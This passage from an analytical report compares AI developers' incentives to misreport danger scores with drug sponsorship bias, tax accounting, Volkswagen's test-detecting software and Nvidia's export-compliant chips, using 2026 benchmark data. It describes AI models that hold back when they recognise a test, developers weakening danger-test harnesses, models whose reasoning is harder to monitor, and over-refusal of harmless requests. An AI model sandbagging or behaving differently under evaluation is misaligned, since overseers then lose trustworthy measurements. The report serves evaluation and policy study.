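| Industry and other sources | −0.67 (12) | −0.33 (12) | +0.21 (10) |
| No industry funding | −1.99 (23) | −0.97 (42) | +0.30 (38) |

A company that got the results it wanted would report a large fall in glucose and little weight gain. Here, only the glucose result fits that expectation.

However, the pattern depends on six studies for glucose and four for weight, and their results varied a lot. The studies with mixed funding don't support it, because they reported smaller effects than the studies with no industry funding. If company money enlarged the effects, they should have reported slightly larger ones. When Abdel‐Sattar and colleagues combined all the studies with any industry funding, the differences from the non-industry studies were no longer statistically significant (p = 0.66 for glucose and 0.23 for weight).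 They call for replication.

If the pattern is real, the dose could explain it. Abdel‐Sattar and colleagues suggest that companies may test higher doses, on more animals and for longer. A higher dose would lower glucose further and add more weight, and so would a longer study, because both effects take time to develop. Using more animals would make the average more precise but not larger. A company would also have a good reason to test high doses in rats, since it wants to find side effects before human trials.

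Nobody has tested whether dose explains the gap between funders in these studies. The team found that researchers had justified their dose in only 22 of the 112 studies, but it didn't compare effects at equal doses. If the gap shrank at equal doses, that would be fairly strong evidence that dose was responsible.

Measuring the effects as standardised differences could also make both look larger. A standardised difference depends on how much the animals vary, and Macleod warns that the same biological effect looks bigger in a tightly controlled experiment. Small groups add to the problem because they give a poor estimate of the variation. A weight gain of five standard deviations is so large that unusually uniform animals seem at least as likely a cause as an unusually strong drug. If so, it is harder to explain why the industry-funded statin studies had small effects, unless their laboratories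 were less tightly controlled.

Dose is the closest thing in drug research to the AI developer's shared score. In the corticosteroid research, funded studies had designs that found fewer harms, but a company that tests a low dose to find fewer harms risks finding less benefit too. To avoid this, it can run one trial at a high dose to demonstrate the benefit and another at a low dose to demonstrate safety. An AI developer with one cyber test has fewer ways to avoid the problem, although it could put more effort into the version of the test for its launch post than into the version for its system card.

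### Conclusions that go further than the results

The evidence that sponsors draw overly favourable conclusions is more consistent than the evidence on their measurements. In Cochrane's 2017 review, results and conclusions agreed less often in company-sponsored studies than in other studies (risk ratio 0.83, 0.70 to 0.98). At that ratio, if they agreed in 90 of every 100 other studies, they would agree in about 75 of every 100 company-sponsored ones.

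In the statin research, about 53% of studies with some industry funding had favourable results, but 95% had favourable conclusions. Among studies without industry funding, the figures were 72% and 75%. The comparison is a little rough because Krauth and colleagues recorded only the results on atherosclerosis, and authors may have based their conclusions partly on other findings. The glitazone studies had hardly any gap between results and conclusions. Of the 24 with some industry funding, 20 had favourable results and 21 had favourable conclusions. Of the 49 without it, 38 had favourable results and 38 had favourable conclusions.

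The corticosteroid research looked at how authors described harms found in their own studies. Among studies with a significant increase in side effects, authors with manufacturer funding were 3.68 times as likely to call the drug safe (2.14 to 6.33). Some of those who called it safe may have been right, since a drug can slightly lower a hormone level without causing symptoms, and funded studies may have found milder effects because their designs differed. Still, "safe" has no numerical definition, so an author can use it loosely without changing any data.

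Systematic reviewers summarise other people's studies, so they have less control over the underlying numbers than the people who ran those studies. Cochrane's *Financial conflicts of interests and results, conclusions, and quality of systematic reviews* found that reviews with financial ties to drug or device companies had favourable conclusions 1.98 times as often as other reviews (1.26 to 3.11). It found no clear difference in their results, but only two small studies had compared them, one covering 124 reviews and the other 14, so the results may still have differed.

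Outsiders who only reran an AI developer's tests would miss this kind of bias, for example in an unexplained rule-out claim.

### Who benefits from which result

If funding pushes results towards what the sponsor needs, two companies with opposite interests should get opposite results on the same question. Some evidence for this comes from the 2012 Cochrane review, which included studies that compared one company's drug with another's. According to Seehusen and Koren, two papers found that the drug under test was 4.64 times as likely to do better when its own manufacturer paid as when the competitor did (2.08 to 10.32). For favourable conclusions, the ratio was 5.90 (2.79 to 12.49). Skill at choosing good drugs can't easily explain this, because a company with that skill should also recognise when its competitor has a good drug.

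In a similar example from food research, *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* (Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero, 2016) examined 31 reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. All four reviews funded by the sweetener industry reached favourable conclusions, and all four funded by the competing sugar and water industries reached unfavourable ones. Fifteen of the other 23 were favourable. The two industry-funded groups are tiny, and the researchers counted inconclusive verdicts as favourable to sweeteners, but chance alone would be unlikely to produce such a complete split between the two industries.

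These comparisons make it plausible that the direction of the bias depends on what the sponsor will use the result for. The animal studies are much weaker evidence for this. The statin results fit the idea only if companies really were being cautious before expensive trials, and the glitazone results show a larger benefit at the same stage of research. The animal studies therefore don't prove that sponsors understate results whenever a low number suits them.

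If the idea carries over to AI developers, understated danger scores would be more worrying than understated results in animals. A drug company has a strong reason to measure carefully, because it pays for the failed trial if it misjudges an animal study. An AI developer that underestimates how much its model could help someone build a weapon saves the cost of the safeguards, while other people bear most of the harm.

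## Firms that report one quantity to two audiences

Companies in many industries regularly face a problem that is rare in drug trials, where the same number is good news for one audience and bad news for another. A company's profit affects both its share price and its tax bill. A carmaker has to satisfy drivers who want performance and regulators who limit exhaust fumes. A US chipmaker wants to sell fast processors abroad, but the government restricts exports of the fastest ones. Companies have responded differently. Some paid tax on profits they hadn't made, Volkswagen sold cars that ran cleanly only during tests, and Nvidia designed slower chips.

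### Paying tax on profits that didn't exist

A company that overstates its profit to investors has to decide what to tell the tax authority. Erickson, Hanlon and Maydew (2004) studied companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, had accused of accounting fraud in 1996–2002. Of 140 accused companies, they used the 27 that had issued suitable corrected accounts. They compared the tax in the original and corrected accounts, and treated the difference as tax on profit that didn't exist.

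For example, Chicago Booth's *How Much Are Nonexistent Earnings Worth?* describes Material Sciences, a company that overstated its 1996 pre-tax profit by $5.6 million. Its original accounts showed $6 million in tax and its corrected accounts showed $3.8 million, so it had paid about $2.2 million in tax on the false profit, or 39 cents per dollar.

Together, the 27 companies overstated their profits by about $3.36 billion and paid about $320 million in extra tax, or 9.5 cents per dollar overstated. The median company paid 8 cents. However, the University of Michigan's *Firms are willing to pay taxes on fraudulent earnings to avoid suspicion* reports that only 15 of the companies paid any current tax on the overstatement, at an average of 20 cents per dollar. So a little over half of the companies gave up cash to impress investors. Of the other 12, six deferred some of the tax, and six had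 tax losses and paid nothing.

The firms probably paid the tax to avoid suspicion. A company that reports an extra $100 million to investors but not to the tax authority has to account for the difference, and an analyst might ask about it. If it pays the tax, the two reports match. Tax inspectors also have little reason to investigate a company that pays too much. The tax came out of the company's money, and the managers who decided to pay it could sell their own shares at the inflated price.

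Erickson and colleagues selected companies accused of overstating their profits, so every company in their sample had already put investors first. Their results therefore do not show that companies usually do this, since a company that understated its profit to save tax would appear in tax-evasion cases instead.

*Firm Responses to Book Income Alternative Minimum Taxes* (Richmond, 2024) studies companies that nobody had accused of fraud. From 1987 to 1989, a US minimum tax took 10% of the amount by which some companies' reported profit exceeded their taxable profit. Richmond followed 845 companies and compared those likely to owe the tax with the rest. The estimated elasticity, the percentage change in reported profit when the share a company keeps after tax rises by 1%, was −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.63 to 0.56). An earlier estimate of 1.7 implied that a 10% tax would cut reported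 profit by about 17%, while the top of Richmond's interval implies a cut of about 6%.

Richmond attributes the disagreement to the tendency of companies with unusually low tax rates in one year to have more normal rates later. This shrinks the gap between the two reported profits even if no company is avoiding the tax. Companies with weaker reasons to impress investors did seem to avoid the tax more.

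The evidence from the current US minimum tax on reported profit is less clear. Bloomberg Government's *The New CAMT Does Not Meaningfully Alter Corporate Tax Outcomes* says only 15 public companies reported paying it in their 2024 filings, and five of them paid a total of $572 million. Congress's forecasters had expected the tax to raise over $34 billion that year. Companies may be avoiding the tax, or the forecast may have been wrong.

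An AI developer whose sales depend on a high cyber score is like a company that needs a high profit. It may accept safeguards so that it can advertise the score, as OpenAI did when it published Astra's cyber results and declared the model Critical. But a tax takes a fraction of each extra dollar, whereas a danger threshold imposes most of its burden at once. Companies respond to such thresholds. After the US tax authority began to require a more detailed return from corporations with at least $10 million in assets, and to audit them much more often, an unusually large number reported assets just below $10 million. The payoff model predicts that scores will cluster just below a danger threshold in the same way.

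### Forcing the two profits together

Companies can also legally report different profits to the two audiences. *Book-Tax Conformity for Corporate Income* (Hanlon and Shevlin, 2005) explains that US companies calculate book income for investors and taxable income for the government. Suppose a company sells washing machines with a warranty. It subtracts estimated repair costs from its book income in the year of the sale, because investors want to know how profitable the sale was. It subtracts repair costs from its taxable income only when it pays for the repairs, because the government doesn't want to rely on the company's estimate.

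The US Treasury found that total book income averaged 1.25 times taxable income in 1990–1994 and reached 1.86 times in 1996. Many people suspected companies of inflating book income and shrinking taxable income, although Hanlon and Shevlin found no convincing evidence of what caused the gap to widen.

Some scholars proposed merging the two figures or bringing them closer together. A company that inflated its profit would then pay more tax, and one that understated it would disappoint investors. The idea that an AI developer's two interests could cancel out relies on the same reasoning.

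Hanlon and Shevlin doubt that merging book and taxable income into one figure would work. They expect the merged figure to follow tax rules, because Congress wouldn't let a private accounting body determine how much tax the government collects. Investors would know this and rely on the figure less, so companies would be freer to minimise it. Investors would also lose information. Hanlon and Shevlin cite research covering 1983–2001 in which changes in book income explained 5.9% of the variation in share returns in an average year, compared with 3.2% for changes in taxable income. Replacing book income with taxable income would therefore lose almost half of a fairly small amount of explanatory power.

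Hanlon, Maydew and Shevlin (2008), in *An unintended consequence of book-tax conformity*, looked at companies that had to change their tax accounting, which brought their taxable income closer to the earnings they reported to investors. Their reported earnings became less informative than those of companies that didn't have to change.

The evidence is mixed on whether companies report more honestly when the profit they report to investors has to be close to the profit they report to tax authorities. *Does Book-Tax Conformity Deter Opportunistic Book and Tax Reporting?* (Tang, 2015) used accounts from 16,739 companies in 32 countries and found less earnings management (adjusting reported profit to suit the company) and less tax avoidance where the two figures had to be closer. *The association between book-tax conformity and earnings management* (Blaylock, Gaertner and Shevlin, 2015) linked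 closer figures to more earnings management. Countries with strict rules on how close the figures must be also differ in other ways, such as how companies raise money and how well courts work, so neither study can isolate the effect of merging the figures.

A company can also get around a shared figure by publishing a second one. *The Role of Non-GAAP Reporting in Conforming Tax Avoidance* studied 2,904 companies from 2003 to 2019, some of which gave investors an unofficial profit figure that left out selected costs. The companies that gave this figure did more of the kind of tax avoidance that also lowers official profit, and saved an estimated $9.6 million a year each. Seneca Foods, for example, adopted an inventory method that reduced both its tax and its official profit, then told investors what its profit would have been under the old method.

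The AI equivalent of merging the figures would be to require a developer to use the same test result in its launch post and its system card. This would make it harder to overstate a model's abilities in the first and understate them in the second. But a single test chosen to suit both documents might be worse at measuring either usefulness or danger, and the developer could still advertise an extra benchmark. A more promising idea from accounting is to allow two figures and require an explanation of the difference. US companies file a schedule with their tax return that reconciles book income with taxable income. A developer could similarly explain why its launch post used a different harness or more attempts than its danger test.

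The main flaw in the comparison with profit is that profit has detailed accounting rules, outside auditors and a paper trail. These don't prevent fraud, and one company in Erickson and colleagues' sample shipped empty boxes to a made-up customer at an employee's address and invoiced for them. But investigators could compare the invoices with real sales, and the company could publish a corrected figure. No comparable rules specify which harness a tester must use or how many attempts a model should get. Two honest testers can therefore get different scores, and it's often unclear what the corrected score would be.

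### Cars that detected the test

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which harm people's health. Reducing these emissions can worsen a car's performance or fuel economy, or make it more expensive to build. According to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, every car sold in the US needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The manufacturer has to show that the car meets the emissions standards.

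In September 2015, the EPA accused Volkswagen of cheating on emissions tests. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, software in the company's diesel cars detected when a car was being tested and turned on the full emissions controls only then. In normal driving, cars with the 2.0-litre engine emitted up to 40 times the allowed amount of nitrogen oxide. That November, the agency made a similar accusation about cars with a 3.0-litre engine, which emitted up to nine times the limit. The cheating affected about 590,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2016.

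Official laboratory tests therefore missed the problem for about six years. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed it by measuring exhaust from cars on ordinary roads, where the software switched to its normal mode. A week after its first accusation, the EPA announced that it would start screening for such software.

In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. EPA's *Announcements for Volkswagen Violations* also lists a settlement of up to $14.7 billion over the 2.0-litre cars, or as much as $29,000 for each of the roughly 507,000 cars. The people responsible probably thought detection was unlikely, since a company that expected to pay that much would hardly have cheated. This suggests that harsh penalties for misreported danger scores would do little good unless developers faced a realistic chance of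 getting caught.

An AI developer could imitate Volkswagen by running its danger tests with a weaker harness than the one it sells. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may also hold back during the test, even if nobody at the company intended this. The developer could then believe its own low score, unlike Volkswagen's engineers, who knew what their software did.

Outsiders would find a developer's test results much harder to check than a car's exhaust. Anyone can buy a car, attach equipment to the exhaust pipe, drive on an ordinary road and compare the reading with a legal limit. Outside testers often can't measure a model's raw ability, because they get the model only with its safeguards on. They also can't test misuse under real conditions, because it is rare and secret. They have to imitate an attacker, and they may do it badly.

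Volkswagen also had an easier problem than a developer with a single cyber score. Its customers didn't want nitrogen oxides, so the company could report low emissions without disappointing them. Its position was closer to that of a developer that uses one test to sell its model and another to measure the model's danger.

### Chips designed to fall below export limits

In October 2022, the US government restricted exports to China of chips that reached two thresholds, one for computing speed and one of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100, a popular chip for training AI models, reached both. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing speed but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. It later made the H800, a similarly modified version of its newer H100.

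Nvidia didn't have to misreport anything, because the A800 was slower at exchanging data. But the chip was still very useful for AI work, which the US government was trying to restrict. In October 2023, the government dropped the data-exchange limit and introduced new limits that covered both modified chips. The main new measure multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation.

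Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, does 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a rating of 2,368, below the limit of 2,400 for a chip with its computing power per unit of area. The H20 calculates much more slowly than the H100 but reads its memory faster, which matters a lot for running a model after training. In April 2025, the US government required a licence to export the H20 too, and its policy on such chips has changed several times since.

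A developer could do something similar by leaving certain virology papers out of the training data or by training the model to lose a dangerous skill. The model's low danger score would then be accurate. The developer could also sell versions with different safeguards, but that restricts access to the ability without removing it. Removing the ability is clearly better for the public than hiding it, unless the developer removes only the few skills that a known test covers.

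The comparison is imperfect because Nvidia's engineers can choose a chip's speed in advance and get within 2% of a limit, while AI developers learn what their model can do only after training it. They can't set its score just below a threshold. They also can't be sure that a skill they remove is gone, since someone with access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) may be able to restore it with further training. Removing a dual-use skill, such as finding software flaws, would also remove something customers pay for.

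## How far marketable and dangerous capabilities are measured by the same tests

In the payoff model, a developer had less to gain from understating a danger score when the same test also helped sell its AI model. In practice, the overlap between tests of marketable and dangerous capabilities varies by domain.

The table compares the tests OpenAI used to advertise GPT-6 Astra with those it used to judge how dangerous the model was. The first list comes from OpenAI's launch post and the second from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both published on 3 September.

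| Domain | Advertised tests | Danger tests | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | ExploitBench, ExploitGym, ExploitBench (June–August 2026), SRE-Bench, SEC-Bench Pro | The same five, plus Sandbox Bench and assessments by experts | Mostly identical |
| Biology and chemistry | GeneBench Pro, MedChemBench, LifeSciBench, HealthBench Professional | Four tests of laboratory troubleshooting, including ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench; four tests of predicting how proteins and viruses behave | Separate tests, related skills |
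| Automated AI research | Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE, FrontierCode | Internal Research Debugging, KernelGen 1P, NanoGPT, PostTrainBench Lite, MLE-Bench Revised | Separate tests, closely related skills |
| Persuasion | None | None, since it isn't one of OpenAI's three danger categories | Nothing to compare |

A score in a system card doesn't necessarily measure a dangerous capability. Notes in OpenAI's launch post show that Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 also covers BenchCAD, a test of professional work, and OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer.

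### One cyber score in two documents

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and cited the model's 100% score on ExploitBench as part of the evidence. Two days later, OpenAI put the same score in the opening paragraph of the launch post.

ExploitBench consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, with partial credit for intermediate steps. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, scored 78.5%.

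OpenAI's system card warns that contamination may have inflated Astra's perfect score, because the model may have learned about these old flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then succeeded by using a different one it had recalled. The launch post also mentions the concern, but only further down. Contamination makes the model look both more useful and more dangerous, so this error doesn't help a company that wants to avoid reaching a danger threshold.

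OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. According to a note in the launch post, Sol's score was low partly because the test limited the number of steps, and Sol reached 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. Astra's score is about seven times Sol's original score, but only a little over three times the higher one. With only 20 flaws, the standard error on Astra's 39.0% could be as large as 11 points, depending on how much the flaws differ in difficulty.

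Contamination does not explain the whole drop from 100% to 39.0%, because the newer test counts only complete attacks, while the older one gives partial credit. OpenAI also notes that some of the 20 flaws may be impossible to exploit fully under the test's conditions.

ExploitGym is larger, with 869 challenges, and gives no partial credit. Astra scored 42.4% and Sol 30.3%. However, GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised model that OpenAI released in June, had already scored 39.5%, and OpenAI didn't classify it as Critical. The two results may come from different versions of the test, but a three-point gap can hardly explain the different classifications. OpenAI also relied on experts, who found that Astra could discover new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks.

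Most buyers can't use the ability behind these scores. OpenAI tested Astra without its normal safeguards, and according to the launch post, the public version will review and patch code but refuse more advanced cyber tasks. The 100% score is therefore a better measure of the underlying model than of the product. It may still help sales, because a customer could take it as a sign of general technical skill, and security firms can apply for wider access.

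### Competing for the highest cyber score

Developers compete for those security firms as customers. On 22 June, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) presented the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber to "trusted defenders", approved users who protect software and networks. It reported a score of 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws, and called this the highest score OpenAI had measured from a single model. OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.5, had scored 81.8%. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives Anthropic's score as 83.8%, so the specialised model moved OpenAI from 2 points behind Anthropic to 1.8 points ahead. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI launches new security tools and updates GPT-5.5-Cyber* quotes a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that advertised the model's "state of the art performance on CyberGym".

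The other scores in OpenAI's June post suggest that it didn't tune its model to the one benchmark it planned to advertise, as a company in such a race might, or at least that the gain was broader. GPT-5.5-Cyber solved about 21% of the CyberGym tasks that GPT-5.5 had failed (3.8 of the remaining 18.2 percentage points), and about 18% on both ExploitGym and SEC-bench Pro. Some of the gain may come from fewer refusals, since OpenAI designed the model to be more permissive as well as more capable.

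OpenAI kept expanding this business while it was deciding how dangerous Astra was. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber and two levels of access for approved defenders. On the programme's page, OpenAI invites security companies to build these models into their products and offers $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to local governments, community banks and others.

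A warning about danger can also attract customers. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that Anthropic considered its Mythos Preview model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics accused the company of exaggerating, and some pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. If they were right, Anthropic overstated a danger that a company trying to avoid restrictions would understate. But similar benchmark scores aren't conclusive, as ExploitGym showed for Astra and GPT-5.5-Cyber.

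### Biology and chemistry

OpenAI's launch post for Astra and its assessment of whether the model reached the High level in biology and chemistry have no tests in common. The launch post reports modest gains over Sol on four science and health tests, including increases from 32.3% to 37.1% on GeneBench Pro and from 59.9% to 60.3% on LifeSciBench. For the High assessment, OpenAI used four other tests, which mostly involve finding and fixing problems in laboratory work. Astra passed the warning score on three of them after OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, and the company treats the model as High.

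Marketable and dangerous capabilities overlap more than their names suggest. For example, a student whose experiment has failed and a novice trying to make a known weapon may both need help with laboratory problems.

OpenAI's tests for the Critical level are even closer to commercial research. In one, the model has to predict how small changes affect a human protein. The test uses unpublished data from Velocity Bio, which makes measurements for drug discovery. OpenAI says this isn't itself a threat, but that the skill could carry over to harmful designs. Dyno Therapeutics developed another test, in which the model predicts how well altered versions of a virus will assemble, which matters to engineers who use viruses to deliver genes. High scores on either test would probably impress a drug company. OpenAI reported both in the system card but left them out of the tables in the launch post.

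Developers also disagree about which questions are dangerous. OpenAI left Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of its comparison on three life-science tests because those models refuse most of the questions. So Anthropic's safeguards block questions that OpenAI uses to advertise its model. Whether a test measures a product's usefulness or its danger therefore depends partly on the company. The refusals don't prove that the questions are hazardous, since the safeguards may be too cautious.

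If separate tests measure marketable and dangerous capabilities, only a careful reader would spot a danger score that was too low. An expert who read both sets of results might notice that a model was excellent at medicinal chemistry but oddly poor at fixing laboratory protocols, though most customers would not.

### AI research and persuasion

One of OpenAI's danger tests for automated AI research is a set of 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 32 out of 41 (78%), which was still below the company's warning level. The other tests include making a small language model train faster and entering machine-learning competitions.

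These tests are separate from the coding benchmarks in the launch post, but both require a model to understand unfamiliar code, change it, run it and find out what went wrong. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the benchmarks in the launch post, Astra scored 57.9% and Sol 37.3%.

PostTrainBench Lite connects the two kinds of test in an unusual way, because the dangerous capability it measures is skill at raising scores on ordinary benchmarks. The model under test has five hours to train a smaller model to do better on a benchmark of mathematics, programming or tool use. Its score is the share of the gap it closes between the benchmark scores of the untrained smaller model and a reference version already trained to follow instructions. If the untrained version scores 20, the reference version 60 and the version Astra trained 50, Astra gets 30/40, or 0.75.

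Persuasion is a dual-use ability, since it could help both a salesperson and a propagandist, but there is no pair of persuasion tests to compare. The closest thing to an advertised test may be Chatbot Arena, where people chat with two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. A persuasive model might win more votes, but people can prefer an answer without changing their minds, so the votes don't measure persuasion.

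### Do general and dangerous abilities rise together?

Separate tests might still give similar results if they all depend on one general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) provided early evidence for this in *Safetywashing*. They gave each of 26 chat models one score for general ability, a weighted average of 12 benchmarks that captured about 71% of the variation between the models. They compared this score with results on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers.

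Models with more general ability also tended to answer more questions about hazardous knowledge correctly. The rank correlations were −0.875 for biology, −0.811 for chemistry and −0.860 for cybersecurity, and they are negative only because Ren and colleagues counted each correct answer as a loss of safety. By comparison, pairs of ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675. This comparison slightly exaggerates how closely hazardous knowledge follows general ability, because general ability was measured by an average of 12 benchmarks, which contains less noise than any one of them.

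The correlation between two AI tests also depends on the range of models compared. It can be strong across models of all sizes but weak among the few best ones. Similarly, height correlates with vocabulary among children aged five to fifteen because older children are taller and know more words, but the correlation would mostly disappear among ten-year-olds. The smallest model in the study had half a billion parameters, and the largest were many times bigger.

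Newer research confirms that models that score well on one capability benchmark tend to score well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a study of 591 models in which the correlation between tests averaged 0.73, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites another study in which it averaged 0.56.

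There may be exceptions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge. However, the analysis included pairs of tests with as few as five models in common. If this pair had only five, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.87 to 0.89.

The name of a test is a poor guide to what it measures. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests of different abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often ranked the models as similarly as two tests of the same ability did. Safety tests with the same label often ranked them differently. Results on BBQ-accuracy, which is supposed to detect social bias, matched results on reasoning tests more closely than results on other bias tests. A developer could therefore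 report progress on bias when its model had only become better at reasoning.

Among the leading models of September 2026, general ability predicted cyber ability poorly. The next table gives scores from OpenAI's launch post for models from three developers. A dash means OpenAI listed no score.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | Danger test for Astra? |
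|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.1.1 | 61.2 | 65.7 | 63.1 | 58.7 | No |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 55.8% | 52.6% | 19.1% | No |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.1% | 67.4% | 73.7% | 73.8% | No |
| HealthBench Professional | 63.4% | 58.1% | 56.4% | 52.1% | No |
| ExploitBench | 100.0% | – | 70% | – | Yes |
| ExploitGym | 42.4% | 30.4% | 22.0% | – | Yes |
| SRE-Bench | 88.0% | – | 12.5% | – | Yes |

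Claude Fable 5.1's ExploitGym score comes from Mythos, a version of the model with fewer safeguards. OpenAI chose the tests and itself ran some of them on rivals' models, so the table may favour Astra.

Both Claude models beat Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several general benchmarks, but Astra was well ahead of both on ExploitGym. With Sol and Claude Fable 5 included, the rank correlation between the two tests is −0.2.

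Five models are far too few to establish a trend. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared two tests of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools) and found a correlation of −0.64 across the first seven models but 0.02 across 18. About a quarter of random groups of seven from the 18 would have given a correlation of at least 0.5 in size, whether positive or negative.

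### Why a correlated test can't replace a danger test

A regulator could try to estimate a model's danger score from its general ability. Ren and colleagues' correlation of 0.875 between the two for biology implies a typical error of about half the standard deviation of the danger scores (√(1 − 0.875²) ≈ 0.48). This is approximate because it treats a rank correlation as an ordinary one. If danger scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the estimate would typically be off by about seven. In the payoff model, developers are tempted to understate the score by at most 10 points, so a regulator could easily miss the understatement.

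A correlation also describes only models as developers built them, so it doesn't show what happens when a developer deliberately changes one. Ren and colleagues describe WMDP as a way to check methods that suppress hazardous knowledge, such as unlearning, which trains a model to lose that knowledge. If unlearning works, the danger score falls while the general score stays about the same. If a capable model has a low danger score, its developer may therefore have made it safer or barely tested it.

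Abilities can also diverge without anyone suppressing them. OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for Sol, and 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, up from 83.0%. But on Dyno Therapeutics' virus-assembly test, OpenAI reports scores of 0.529 for Sol and 0.528 for Astra, and on an older test of designing DNA sequences, the score fell from 13.7% to 11.27%. Anyone who predicted Astra's biological design skill from its progress in mathematics and cybersecurity would have overestimated it.

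A large gap between general ability and a danger score is still a good reason to ask the developer for an explanation.

### Tests of what a model will do

All the danger tests so far measure ability, or what a model can do if it tries, while other safety tests measure behaviour, or what it does when it has a choice. OpenAI used the hardest ExploitGym tasks for both. To test behaviour, it planted targets outside the assigned task and checked whether the model would attack them instead of doing the task. Sol did so in 56% of tests according to OpenAI's safety post and 48% according to the launch post, while Astra never did.

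A developer testing whether its model misbehaves wants a good score, because neither customers nor regulators want an agent that breaks into other people's systems. This incentive is like a drug company's interest in finding few side effects, so any bias should make the model look better behaved than it is.

OpenAI also advertises these results. Its launch post gives failure rates of 2.4% for Astra, 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 22.0% for Sol on an internal test of safety in computer use, which outsiders can't easily repeat. The post also includes an unwelcome result, that OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's.

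More capable models don't necessarily behave better. In Ren and colleagues' data, they did better on a test of moral knowledge (a correlation of 0.82) but were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear (a correlation of −0.67 on a test where a higher score means less flattery).

Refusal tests are a partial exception to the rule that everyone wants a good score. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 134 models and found that the benchmarks measured three separate traits, one of which was strictness. Models that did well on HarmBench, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether it also refuses harmless ones (a correlation between −0.67 and −0.77). A developer that makes its model stricter may please a regulator but annoy customers whose harmless requests it refuses.

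Some safety tests measure ability as well as behaviour. AgentHarm gives an AI agent harmful tasks with several steps, and Wang and colleagues calculated a safety score from how little of each task the agent completed. An agent that tries and fails therefore looks as safe as one that refuses. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of their 18 models on this measure, but it had the second-lowest score on GPQA, a difficult science test, and was the worst at recognising harmless records of agents' actions as harmless. Its good AgentHarm score may reflect inability more than refusal, and a more capable version could score worse.

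The results of behaviour tests also depend on whether the model recognises that it is being tested. On 9 September, OpenAI revised its system card to say that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that Astra is reliable in other settings, and that readers should consider the results alongside evidence that the model can recognise tests.

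## How testing effort and scoring rules move a score

A tester can greatly raise or lower a model's score, even across a danger threshold, without falsifying anything. The score depends on the number of attempts, the harness, the time limit and the scoring rule.

### Counting more attempts

Suppose a model solves a certain task 15% of the time when it gets one attempt, and so fails 85% of the time. If its attempts are independent, it fails twice in a row 0.85 × 0.85 = 72% of the time, and ten times in a row 0.85¹⁰ = 20% of the time. In the other 80% of cases, it succeeds at least once. In general, if a model solves a task with probability p in one attempt, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is:

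1 − (1 − p)^k

Extra attempts matter most when success is rare. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, fifty attempts have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once, so an attacker who can make fifty attempts may well get a result that a tester who tried once would almost certainly miss.

The formula applies to a single task and can be very misleading when used on an average over many tasks. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If Sol had a 55.9% chance on every task, it would have solved 96% within four attempts, so most of its failures must have been on tasks it could hardly ever solve. Astra went from 88.0% to 99.2%, so it could solve nearly all the tasks it had failed the first time.

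Whether extra attempts should count depends on whether the user can recognise a success. A hacker finds out quickly if an attack has worked, so they can run a model fifty times and keep the one attack that works. Someone following laboratory advice may need weeks to discover that it was wrong.

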